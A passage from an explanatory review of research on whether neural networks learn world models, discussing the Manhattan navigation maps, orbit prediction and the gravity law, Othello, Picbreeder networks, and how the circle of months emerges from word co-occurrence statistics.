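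Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes generated by the model trained on random walks. The map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the model's map. However, the flaws in its map did little harm to the model's navigation until detours were very frequent. With 75% of turns replaced, 74% of its routes were still valid.

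*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes the conclusion. Its interventions on a model's activations indicate that the model has a faithful map of the streets and uses it to navigate, and the paper traces the failures to other causes. It argues that a transformer may need several mechanisms, including one to represent the environment and one to track the model's own situation within it. This is plausible, because a driver with a perfect map can still give impossible directions after losing track of the car's location.

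*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that training a model to predict several turns at once improves its compression precision on the Manhattan routes, so the low scores aren't an unavoidable result of training on sequences.

To help determine whether the map is at fault, researchers could intervene after a detour, replacing the part of the activations that represents the model's location with the correct value. If the model then found valid routes, its map would be good and the problem would be how it tracks its location. If it still chose streets that don't exist, the map would be wrong.

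### Orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit decades before Newton explained the orbit by a force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict planets' positions had also learned the structure Newton described. The transformer was trained on 10 million simulated sequences, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

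They then trained the model further on a few examples with a new kind of output and looked at how it generalised. If the model relied on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it should have learned functions of these quantities easily and given similar answers for similar states, but it did neither reliably.

They also trained it to predict the force on each planet and used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. The correct formula is

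F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law in every sample, so the method can find the law when the right information is available.

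A similar test with Othello suggests that these models instead learn a coarser relation, "allows the same next moves", which is all that their training required. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the board after a series of moves, its board often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Models also tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. These results don't contradict Nanda and colleagues' success in reading the board with a probe, because a model that learns a new task may not rely on everything a probe can read.

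Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up of the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared in the recovered coordinates as four fuzzy clouds. Coordinates this imprecise give an inaccurate distance r, which makes 1/r² hard to compute.

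They instead gave their networks continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. What the networks learned then depended on how much of the past they could see. With many past positions, they fitted an ellipse, like Kepler. With only the most recent positions, they developed representations of force, like Newton. The physics suggests why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

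2 × the current position − the previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Gravity determines only the last term, so a network that sees just two positions has good reason to compute it.

Liu and colleagues' result counters the claim that transformers can't learn the force law from orbits, but it also shows that a network can predict orbits without learning that law. A network that fits ellipses shares a structure with the orbits, though not the force law Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits, with a single planet and a sun whose mass never changed. A stronger test would train a short-context network on Vafa and colleagues' solar systems and repeat the search for a formula. If the same inverse-square law appeared in every sample, the original failure would have come from the set-up.

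### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares networks with the same output more directly. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so that it draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks, using ordinary gradient-based methods, to draw almost identical pictures.

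The networks were organised very differently inside. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye without altering the rest, whereas changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted the picture in a disorderly way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because it mixes up features that could vary independently.

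This proves that the same output doesn't guarantee the same internal structure. But drawing a single picture is a very narrow task, since the network never has to draw the skull with its mouth open. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that succeed at many goals, so the two results are compatible. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have disordered representations, but their experiment doesn't show this. One useful test would be to train networks on a growing variety of skulls and change single weights again. If the disorder remained even when the networks could draw new combinations of features, success at a wider range of tasks wouldn't require an orderly structure either.

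### Where the geometry comes from

When researchers do find a match between a language model and the world, Williams warns that it may be a by-product of a match with text. Recent work shows how this could happen for the circle of months. Suppose that how often two months occur near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and give each pair this score:

score = cos(30° × the number of months between them).

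January then scores 1 with itself, 0.87 with February and December, 0 with April and −1 with July. As with "king" and "queen", we want vectors whose dot products reproduce the scores. If we place the months 30 degrees apart around a circle of radius 1, their dot products equal these scores. The circle thus follows from the counts, so the training doesn't have to specify that the year is a cycle.

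Real counts won't follow a cosine exactly, but any score that depends only on the gap is a sum of waves with one, two, three or more cycles per year. If the score falls smoothly with the gap, the slowest wave is usually the strongest and gives the circle. The faster waves bend the circle into further dimensions, which may be why the loops that Modell and colleagues found in Mistral weren't flat. Calendar years don't repeat, so the same reasoning gives an open curve for them.

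In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) develop this explanation and test it on word vectors and language models. They also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle survived in word vectors. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season. For example, "January" and "February" both occur near "snow", so their vectors can be similar even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

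Mirroring text and mirroring the world overlap, because text partly reflects the world. "Snow" occurs near "January" because snow falls in January, at least where many of the texts come from. A model that learned only how often words occur together would still have learned something about the seasons. But the geometry should follow the text where the two differ. GPT-2's uneven spacing of years may be an example, if the texts discuss recent years in more detail.

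A controlled experiment could show more clearly whether a model's circle of months comes only from word co-occurrence counts. Researchers could add stories to the training data about a festival held every April and October, so that the two months share many neighbouring words, without changing any facts about the calendar. If the circle came only from counts, April and October should move closer together. If they stayed on opposite sides and the model still answered questions about dates correctly, it would have learned the order of the months from more than these counts. If they did move, returning their vectors to their old positions would show whether the model's answers depend on the circle.
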